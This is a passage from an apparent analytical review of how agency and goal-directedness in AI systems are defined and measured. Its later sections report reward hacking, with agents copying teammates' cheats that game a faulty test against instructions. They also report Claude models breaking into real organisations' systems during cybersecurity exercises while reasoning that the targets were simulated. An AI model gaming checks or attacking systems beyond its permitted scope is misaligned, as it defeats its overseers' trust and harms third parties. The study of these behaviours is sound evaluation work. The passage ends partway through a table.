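The best reply to their objection is that interventions can test the claims of a probe's designers. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, identified 11 channels that seemed to track the location of cheese in a maze. They then edited the channels to have a positive value near another square they chose. In 13-by-13 mazes, the normalised probability that the network would follow the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

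A goal that merely fits past behaviour gives no reason to expect that changing these particular numbers will redirect the network to a particular square. The researchers made a prediction that could have failed, whatever examples had led them to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, warn that using this kind of evidence to show that a system has a model of the world risks being circular, because expecting the system to adapt sensibly to an edit already assumes that it has such a model. This would be a serious problem if the experimenters had assumed that the network would adapt, but they measured whether it did and compared the result with those of other edits.

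A successful edit doesn't show what the researchers changed. The channels may represent where the cheese is, in which case the edit gave the network a false belief without changing its goal. The Sokoban edits changed a plan but not the boxes or targets. To show that they had changed a goal, researchers would have to make a network seek something else while its representation of the maze stayed accurate.

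Even that wouldn't settle whether the network is an agent. A thermostat stores a target temperature, and turning the dial from 20 to 23 degrees makes the room warmer, as predicted. The target is inside the device and controls its behaviour, so it is more than an as-if goal. But the thermostat still fails Kenton and colleagues' test, as the rewired heater showed. People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent even though they already know how it works inside.

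### Which layers, which moments and which goals

Researchers who look inside a network also have to decide where and when to look. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how much this can matter. Its researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned about its move. One set of probes predicted whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and another predicted the model's next ten moves.

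| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of map probe, on 11-by-11 grids | 39.1% accuracy for a linear probe, 75.7% for a small neural network |
| When they read the map | About 75% accuracy before reasoning, 60% after |
| When they read the next move | 41.5% accuracy before reasoning, 66.5% after |
| Which layers they edited | No change in 456 attempts with one layer, a change every time with all layers |

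After the reasoning, the network's map was less accurate and its next move was easier to read than before, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to read before the reasoning. The probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the researchers left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming.

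The choice of layer affects the causal evidence even more. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Testing a single layer would suggest that it didn't control the move. Replacing the activations in all layers changed the move, but doing this for the text of the map is almost the same as giving the model a different map. It shows that the model uses the map, but not where, or whether, the model represents a goal.

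The researchers also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. They suggest that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real map better than the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough guide to what the model was acting on.

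Finally, a probe can only detect goals that someone has thought to include. In a separate test, some grids contained a key that opened nothing. When one of two equally short routes passed the key, the model picked it up 67.3 percent of the time, perhaps because keys allow progress in many games. The map probes had no label for a key, so they could not have detected this preference.

### What a capable policy must contain

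Richens and colleagues avoid the choice of layers and probes by proving a theorem about the policy alone. In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules. The agent observes the state in full and can get from any state to any other. It picks its actions based on the goal it is given, without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the charger, then go to the door", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

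If all of this holds, anyone who can give the agent goals and record its actions can estimate the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The mouse on ice lands on the right 75 percent of the time when it chooses right. Suppose it can return to the middle and try again. The goal is to choose right 100 times and either land on the right at most k times or land there more than k times. The mouse signals its bet with its first action. If k is 60, a perfect agent bets on "more than 60", and if k is 90, it bets on "at most 90". It switches at k = 75, so P is about 0.75. Each try has two subgoals (making the move and landing on the required side), so with the opening signal the goal has depth 201. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees that the estimate of P is off by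 at most about 0.046.

In this sense, a policy that can reach a wide enough range of goals must encode how its environment works. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the transitions with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to stochastic policies, as long as δ is below one half.

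The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan, since it would apply equally to an enormous lookup table that met the conditions. It doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can have an optimal policy from which no limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred.

More importantly for frame-dependence, the theorem applies only after someone has specified the agent, its goals and its environment. In the game with the coloured lamp, moving the boundary across the greyscale step changes the environment's transitions, so "the policy contains a model of its environment" is a different claim in each case. The theorem also assumes that the system is good at reaching goals, so it can't be used to determine whether the system has goals.

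The result is much weaker for a policy that serves only one reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward that varies between states. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, because there are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the optimal policy.

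For the mouse in the three-by-three grid, which has four possible moves in each square, this comes to 9 × log₂ 4, or 18 bits, just enough to record one move for each square. Fully describing an environment of this size takes 288 separate probabilities, so an optimal policy for one reward leaves most of the environment unknown.

Even this information depends on knowing the reward. Suppose the mouse on ice always chooses right, and the cheese is usually on the right. An observer who knows that the mouse wants cheese and chooses well can infer that it lands on its chosen side more than half the time. If the observer thinks instead that it wants to avoid cheese, they will infer from the same choice that the ice usually sends it the other way. Richens and colleagues describe a similar relationship between an agent's policy, goal and environment, in which knowing two can help recover the third.

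## Whether some frames are better than others

Measuring behaviour requires choosing a boundary and a list of possible goals, and studying a network's activations requires choosing layers and labels. Abel and colleagues infer from choices like these that agency is frame-dependent. This could mean that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first fixing a frame, or that the answer changes from one reasonable frame to another.

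Measuring agency could require a frame without the result depending on which reasonable frame is chosen. Similarly, "tall" means little without a comparison group, but a woman of 2.2 metres is tall compared with any ordinary group of adults. Abel and colleagues say in their abstract that any measurement of agency needs a frame. In their main text, they add that whether a system counts as having agency depends on what the observer accepts as meaningful pursuit of a goal.

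### What the premises support

The argument supports the first claim well for every system, because nobody can apply the four conditions before deciding what each one requires.

The second claim has less consistent support. The premise about boundaries covers nearly all agents, but moving a boundary may only change which system is under discussion. The premise about causal variables is only that certain cases exist, and the premise about adaptivity covers "many" systems. Only the premise about goals implies that the verdict depends on a choice for nearly all systems, and that choice is called arbitrary without any comparison of the options. Some systems could therefore still count as agents in every reasonable frame, and others in none.

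A verdict on agency also combines several conditions, and observers can apply each one differently yet reach the same verdict. For example, two observers might both deny that the frozen table moving the mouse through the three-by-three grid is an agent. One accepts "it seeks cheese" as its goal because the mouse ends up at the cheese, but counts only changes to the table as adapting. The other counts any change in the mouse's moves as adapting, but accepts the goal only if the mouse still finds the cheese after someone has moved it.

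| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a goal | Yes | No |
| Adapts | No | Yes |
| Is an agent | No | No |

A third observer could apply the lenient standard on both points and might then call the table an agent. So we can infer agency from the separate conditions if observers may combine any choices. Abel and colleagues don't discuss which combinations are reasonable, and it isn't obvious that this one is.

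Some systems would get the same verdict under any plausible frame. A boulder warming in the sun "adapts" if any change in output counts, but it still isn't the source of its actions, because nobody has proposed plausible variables under which it would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A person cooking dinner counts as an agent whether the boundary runs along her skin or around the frying pan, and whether adapting means turning down the heat or using less salt next time. Someone could invent a frame that reverses these verdicts, but the same method would make a person's weight frame-dependent, since people could be weighed without their left legs.

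Some of these choices may be choices of definition rather than of frame. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet", and few people would say that being a planet depends on a reference frame. Similarly, someone who requires changes in parameters and someone who accepts any change in output may mean different things by "adapts", even though they could agree about everything the thermostat does.

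Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent under any definition. They may be right about boundaries and causal variables, which an observer has to choose again for each new system. But a definition could include the standard for goals and adaptation, which would leave the observer less to choose.

### The comparison with physics

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where there are rules for converting measurements made in one frame into those made in another. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, someone on the platform adds the speed of the train and gets 31. At speeds near that of light, special relativity replaces this addition with a more complicated rule. Some quantities are invariant, meaning that every observer gets the same value. In special relativity, observers moving at different constant velocities disagree about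 the time Δt and the distance Δx between two events, but they agree about (cΔt)² − (Δx)², where c is the speed of light.

Abel and colleagues give no conversion rules or invariants for agency. It is possible to work out a rule for one toy case, the mouse on the slippery floor. Let p be the probability that the mouse pushes off toward the cheese, and r the probability that the floor carries it the way it pushed. It then travels toward the cheese with probability

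q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Its maximum entropy goal-directedness is ln 2 − H(p) with the boundary at its feet and ln 2 − H(q) with the floor's effect included, where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). If p is 0.9 and r is 0.8, then q is 0.74, and moving the boundary outward lowers the score from 0.37 to 0.12. An observer who knows q and r can calculate p unless r is 0.5, in which case the path gives no information about the pushes.

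The conversion works only because r describes everything between the two boundaries. For an Atari player, the corresponding description might be half a neural network, whereas in physics the relative velocity is enough, whatever the train contains. No formula could convert "it adapts, counting any change in output" into "it adapts, counting changes in parameters". Whether a system adapts by one standard doesn't determine whether it adapts by the other, so the observer has to examine the system again.

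People using different frames can agree on some facts, such as whether the heater stays on after someone rewires it, or the average reward of a fixed policy. But these are facts about behaviour, and nobody has shown how to combine them into a measure of agency that is the same in every frame.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a car's speed also depends on the reference frame, and it isn't a matter of opinion. The objection still has some force against Abel and colleagues' use of the word "arbitrary". If nothing favours one frame over another and nothing connects their results, it is hard to say what observers using different frames are all measuring.

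An observer may need a frame to judge agency, but the frame can still be wrong. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures agency partly by empowerment, the most information that a system's actions could carry about what happens next. If two actions lead to two distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is 1 bit. In one test, an outside schedule controls what happens, so the correct model gives 0 bits, but a model that treats the schedule as the system's own choice gives 1. The same mistake would make a heater on a timer seem to choose when to warm the room. Tsiokos accepts that the result depends on choices such as the time horizon and what counts as outside, but treats them as part of specifying what is being studied.

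### Real patterns and useful models

According to Dennett, we should use the frame that predicts best. He didn't think this made agency a fiction, because the pattern that his Martians miss in the stockbroker's behaviour is there whether or not anyone looks for it.

There may not be a single best frame. Rajcic and Søgaard say that on Dennett's view, several equally valid interpretations can coexist if each makes successful predictions in its own context. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also treats the intentional stance as optional and says there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. But several good frames need not conflict. A hotel guest predicts what the thermostat will do by assuming that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, while the electrician who repairs it predicts this from the wiring. They disagree only if their predictions differ, and then they can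 check them against what the thermostat does.

An interpretation can fit a system without predicting anything about it. In a classic paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, in which an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive. But the observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial. Finding that a thermostat has "beliefs" in this sense adds nothing to finding that it regulates the temperature. Such results leave out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework.

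Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They argue that if attributing goals to a system is justified only by its usefulness for prediction, a researcher can't claim to have discovered a property inside the system by measuring its goal-directedness. They also cite research on mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks an animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Describing the mouse as pursuing a goal could then predict its behaviour well and still be wrong about how its brain works.

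That is a good reason not to infer a stored goal from successful predictions, but it doesn't show that the predictions are subjective. Goal-directedness could be a relation between a system and a model and still be something people can get right or wrong, just as whether a key fits a lock depends on both but isn't a matter of opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems into realistic simulations and record features such as persistence than try to define or detect goals. This would avoid some disputes about what a mouse wants, but it would still require a frame. If a mouse meets a closed door, wanders off and returns a minute later, someone has to decide whether it persisted. Rajcic and Søgaard note that it is uncertain how well a simulation represents real use, especially as people change how they use these systems.

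### Systems that make their own boundary

Other researchers, mostly in biology and philosophy, think some of these choices should not be left to the observer. They include Barandiaran and colleagues and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, whose work Abel and colleagues also used for their four conditions. On their organisational view, a living agent produces and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and its goals come from what it needs to keep existing.

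In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that a reinforcement-learning agent gets its norms from the engineer who supplies the reward. Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't change this, because an engineer designed that too. One could trace an animal's rewards to the needs of its body, such as a stable temperature, and those needs to evolution. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon look for the simplest thing that could do both.

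Hamidi and Deacon's candidate is a hypothetical particle, somewhat like a virus, that combines two chemical processes. In one, catalysts help to produce each other. In the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would run itself out, but the container holds the catalysts in place and the catalysts make the material for the container, so the particle can repair itself after damage. A candle flame also maintains a pattern for a while, but it does so by using up what it depends on. Hamidi and Deacon think the particle has an unambiguous boundary and a norm of its own, because it can succeed or fail at persisting.

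López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar distinction. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but a user or designer gives the thermostat its function, while the parts of a cell have theirs because they help keep the cell going. On their account, an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in the light of possible futures. They criticise some earlier organisational accounts, including one by Moreno and Matteo Mossio, for treating agency as a basic feature of life without explaining how it could emerge gradually.

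Some systems maintain their own boundaries, and this is the best available reason for thinking that some boundaries are not up to the observer. If a membrane breaks and the cell rebuilds it, the line around the cell describes something the cell does. Current reinforcement-learning systems don't do anything comparable. The program that plays an Atari game doesn't build or repair its computer, and it would run the same way if an engineer counted the emulator as part of it. A thermostat and a frozen policy don't maintain their boundaries either, and training the policy further would not change that.

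The observer's choices still matter somewhat. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that which parts of an organism play which causal roles can change with the scale of the description and with what one is trying to explain. The view also answers a narrower question than it may seem to, since knowing that a chess program can't repair its hardware doesn't help an opponent guess whether it will defend its queen. The negative verdict applies only to current systems, because Hamidi and Deacon think engineers might be able to reproduce the mechanism in other materials.

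### Choosing by the length of the description

Dennett prefers the frame that predicts best. This preference becomes more exact if one also counts the length of the description used to make the prediction. The rule is then to choose the description with the shortest total length, including the corrections needed wherever it is wrong.

The description "on below 20 degrees" predicts every output of the thermostat. The description "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is no shorter once one adds that the heater warms the room, so the rule favours treating the thermostat as a device.

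Suppose a frozen maze-running policy has 10 million parameters of 16 bits each. A full copy takes 160 million bits and predicts every move. Suppose a program that assumes the policy takes a short route to the cheese takes 10,000 bits and predicts 95 percent of the moves correctly. With four possible moves, and errors spread evenly over the other three, correcting the program's errors takes about 0.37 bits per move.

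| Moves observed | Goal plus corrections | Copy of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 0.4 million bits | 160 million bits |
| 100 million | About 37 million bits | 160 million bits |
| 1 billion | About 366 million bits | 160 million bits |

The goal gives the shorter description until about 440 million moves, after which the copy does. This rule therefore makes the verdict depend on how long someone watches, even though the policy stays the same. The verdict also depends on what they already know, since an engineer who has the parameters on disk doesn't need to include them in the description. The rule is a sensible way to choose a description for a particular job, but it can't be used to decide which job matters.

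People disagree about whether a short description is a sign of agency. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) describes a definition on which a system is not an agent if a short formula captures its behaviour. On this definition, predicting a real agent would require the whole record of its past experience. The thermostat again doesn't count as an agent. The frozen policy's short route-to-the-cheese program, which earlier counted in favour of agency, now counts against it. But a long table of random moves has no short description either, so being hard to compress can't be enough for agency.

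### Markov blankets

Other researchers look for a boundary in the statistics of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that separates the variables inside a system, z, from everything outside, s, in the sense that

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

Once someone knows the blanket, they can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. Suppose a thermostat contains a timer that prevents the boiler from restarting too soon. Someone with a full record of the sensor readings and the boiler switch could learn nothing more about the timer from the weather, so the readings and the switch are a blanket around the timer. The readings correspond to observations in reinforcement learning, and the switch corresponds to actions.

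Too many boundaries qualify as blankets. In a frozen network without connections that skip layers, the numbers in any one layer, together with the final output, separate the later layers from the earlier ones and the game. So a blanket can sit at the screen or partway through the network, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, acknowledge that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system, and that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. Many researchers had required the blanket to consist of the same elements over time. That requirement excludes a flame, which moves along a fuse, but includes any segment of the fuse. Beck and Ramstead instead apply Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes.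 Their algorithm labels each element as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change from moment to moment.

They tried it on a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, based on the forces between the balls, always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often found one of two divisions:

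- The moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on. The resting balls are the environment, and the boundary appears briefly during collisions.
- The resting balls are the boundary. The balls that swing on one side are the object, and those that swing on the other side are the environment.

Both make sense, since people see the toy either as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that affect each other. For the fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object. It sometimes labelled the burned part instead, but that division scored worse as a model of the data. So the extra principle can rule out some frames, even if it leaves more than one good option.

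A Markov blanket can supply a boundary for a thermostat or a frozen policy, but it doesn't identify agents, because an observer still has to decide what counts as a goal and as adapting. A burning fuse, for example, has an object and a boundary but no obvious goal. Beck and Ramstead say their labels are useful for prediction and have no special metaphysical significance.

### Conditions that an agent must meet

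Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. They propose a condition that is necessary for agency but not sufficient, based on three classes of system. A Class I system only rescales its input, so that someone who knew how it worked could recover the input from the output, apart from noise. A Class II system changes its input irreversibly, but by a fixed rule, and it can have memory. In a Class III system, the rule T itself changes with the system's past output:

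Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here, I is the input, R is the output, ε is noise, and G determines how the output changes the rule. Only a Class III system could be an agent.

Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I. This is odd, because nobody could recover the input from the output when the thermostat may be "on" at either 12 or 18 degrees. In their simulation, a clock switches the thermostat regardless of its input. By their definitions, a real on/off thermostat seems to belong in Class II, but it fails the condition in either class.

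The frozen policy is harder to place. They list recurrent neural networks in Class III without saying whether this includes frozen ones. Their main example of Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. They say its rule is fixed because its governing equations and parameters don't change, even though its internal state does. By that reasoning, a frozen recurrent policy also belongs in Class II, and fails.

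Kagan and colleagues' example of Class III is a memristor with extra variables that slowly adjust the strength and offset of its input. But fixed equations govern those variables too, so an observer can count them as memory, which makes the system Class II, or as part of the rule, which makes it Class III. When they swept the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz, the gain (how strongly the output responds to the input) did settle down in a plain memristor and rise in the adaptive one. However, they calculated the gain over a sliding window of about four seconds, and slow changes in memory could look like changes in the rule over a window that short. Their framework therefore still has some of the dependence on perspective that they object to.

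*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* puts the important boundary inside the system, between two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network. The higher level is a list of symbols that spells out an equation. For example, the equation might require that applying functions X and then Y gives the same result as applying Y and then X. Feedback adjusts the lower level until the equation holds. The system is an agent if the list of symbols also changes according to a law of its own, so that feedback then adjusts the lower level to fit a new equation.

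A thermostat with a dial fails because a person changes its target. A frozen policy seems to fail too, because it has no evident law for rewriting such equations. A programmable thermostat that lowers its own target every night comes fairly close to passing, but the paper requires targets to be relationships rather than absolute values such as 16 degrees.

The paper also proves that if a single law at the lower level determines everything, the higher level has no causal power of its own. This creates a problem for the paper's model, because something physical has to store the list of symbols. If an observer includes that storage among the lower-level quantities, a single law seems to cover the whole system, and the proof would apply to it. Whether the system is an agent would again depend on how the observer lists its variables.

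Tsiokos's conditions are easier to meet. An agent must have empowerment and be able to persist. To persist, it needs a set of safe states in which it always has the resources for some action that is certain to lead to another state in the set. A thermostat can meet both conditions if the modeller counts 15 to 25 degrees as safe and treats "on" and "off" as its options. Empowerment depends on what the available actions could do, not on how the system chooses between them. A mouse in the middle of the three-by-three grid has an empowerment of 2 bits for one move, because its four moves lead to four different squares. The figure is the same whether the mouse is controlled by a frozen policy, a program that is still learning, or one that picks moves by flipping coins.

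| Rule | Thermostat | Frozen policy | What the observer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest overall description | Device | Goal-seeker at first, device after enough moves | How long to watch and what to treat as known |
| Markov blanket with Occam's razor | Boundary only | Boundary only | Standards for goals and adaptation |
| Empowerment and persistence | Can pass | Can pass | Options, safe states and time horizon |
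| Class III processing | Fails | Fails if its changing state counts as memory | What is memory and what is the rule |
| A higher-level law of its own | Fails | Seems to fail | Which variables belong to the lower level |
| Makes its own boundary and norms | Fails | Fails | Scale of the description |

Each of these rules leaves some choices open, but some verdicts are still better than others. The thermostat fails the three most demanding conditions, and describing it as a goal-seeker doesn't make the description any shorter. It passes only where the modeller supplies its options and its safe states. This is fairly strong evidence that an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent in any demanding sense, even though that judgment also depends on a frame. The frozen policy fails the demanding conditions too, but a goal can be the best short description of what it does. People who call it an agent and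 people who don't may both be right about the policy and be using the word for different purposes.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) takes this approach explicitly. It accepts that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and chooses one that involves deliberating with a model of the world because its subject is free will. Someone who wants to know whether a system has interests of its own has reason to ask whether it maintains itself. If the question is what a maze-running policy will do when the cheese moves, predictions based on a goal should be compared with those based on a simpler rule, in mazes where the two differ. The purpose rules out some frames, though it doesn't determine every detail of the frame. For example, a frame that leaves out the heater's effect on the room can't show whether the thermostat would respond to rewiring.

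## Which system an evaluation tests

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding assistant will cheat on the automated tests that check its work. The assistant is a language model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that runs inside a scaffold. The company could be asking about any of four systems:

| System | What it includes | What can change while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The frozen parameters | Only the text it receives |
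| The model with its scaffold | Also the instructions, tools, stored notes and control loop | The notes and the record of earlier steps |
| A team | Several models with scaffolds, and whatever they share | The work that members leave for each other |
| The training process | The learning algorithm, the practice tasks and rewards, and the people who choose them | The parameters |

The answer may be reassuring for one of these systems and worrying for another. Even "the model" can mean more than one thing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts one network as two models if it runs at two settings for how much it reasons before answering.

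### One model under several scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. In another, a planner, an actor and a rater divided the work, and in the third, the model wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

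The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so how the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar results from other people's tests ("harness" is another word for scaffold). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent under a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent under Anthropic's own. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made more difference than changing the model.

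*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold changed how many tokens the models used, rather than their scores. One model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 1.3 million under another.

A different scaffold can also change how models rank. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku under one scaffold and finished behind it under another. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.667 to 0.400, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 15.

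Hardy and colleagues worked out how far such rankings can be trusted. They treat differences between models that persist across scaffolds as signal, and a model's luck in getting a scaffold that suits it as noise. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_model / (V_model + V_fit / k)

where V_model is the variance of the persistent differences, V_fit is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.67 and ten give 0.91. Adding tasks can't raise the first figure.

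They applied the full version of this method to nine sets of tasks. Rankings of model-scaffold combinations had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. The lowest, 0.148, was for a set of web-browsing tasks, where an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

A score from one scaffold measures the model and scaffold together. If a model outscores others under several quite different scaffolds, it is fair to credit the model itself with the lead. A high score under any scaffold shows that the model can do the task with that much help, but a model that scores low might still succeed with a different scaffold.

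Zhang and colleagues go further and attribute adaptation and recovery from errors to the scaffold, because the model retains only what the scaffold shows it. This seems too strong, because recovery from a failed command also depends on how the model responds to the scaffold's error report.

Scaffolds can also affect tendencies. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results. But when a scaffold split each question into parts for copies of the model to answer, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score worsened by 16.8 points and Llama 4's improved by 18.8.

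When this scaffold split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies received open-ended questions. The greyscale step in the game with the coloured lamp similarly removed information. If the boundary includes the scaffold, the system answered the same question differently, whereas the model considered alone answered a different question.

### Agents that can see each other's work

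*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in groups of agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

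Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The total counts each session of a model as one agent and counts it again in each round. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 4 of 60 agents (7 percent) cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each agent could open a file containing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Each submission was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

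This comparison alone doesn't prove that seeing the cheat caused the difference, because agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. In another experiment, Vaid planted the cheats in the file, and a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent.

The starting figure of 44 percent is much higher than 7 percent, apparently because of one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence without any teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated. The instructions therefore account for part of the difference between working alone and working in a team.

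Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents worked honestly. Nothing was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

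The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Tests of single agents and tests of groups support different statements about a tendency to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats with probability 0.04 when it sees only honest work and 0.94 when it sees an accepted cheat. If a share x of the agents see one, the group's overall rate of cheating is

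0.04(1 − x) + 0.94x

This is about 5 percent if x is 0.01 and 49 percent if x is 0.5. An evaluator can measure both probabilities by testing one agent at a time, if they think to show it a teammate's cheat. But x depends on how often an agent cheats first, which agents read whose work and whether the automated check accepts the cheat. Measuring x requires running the group, and the result applies to groups organised the same way.

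"This model rarely cheats when it works alone" and "teams of this model often cheat" can both be true of the same parameters. Anderson similarly concludes from real cases, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that the safety of individual agents often fails to carry over to groups.

Neither statement shows that the team is itself an agent with the goal of cheating. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether the behaviour changes when cheating is no longer rewarded. It changed only partly. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. As in Kwon and colleagues' experiments with flipped rewards, some of the copying didn't depend on the results of cheating.

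### A simulation with real targets

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic tested several Claude models on exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and in four incidents they broke into the systems of real organisations.

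At least two goals fit what the models did. One is to solve the exercise whatever harm this causes, and the other is to solve it without harming anyone outside it. Both goals permit the same attacks in a simulation, but only the first permits them on real targets. The incidents could therefore distinguish the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but only if the models could tell that the targets were real.

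In July, Anthropic mostly accepted the models' written reasoning, which often described the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, after more tests, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

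The evidence for biased reasoning was strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during its incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs that the systems were real at only about 1 percent of its steps.

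The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents after changing what the models had read or written:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
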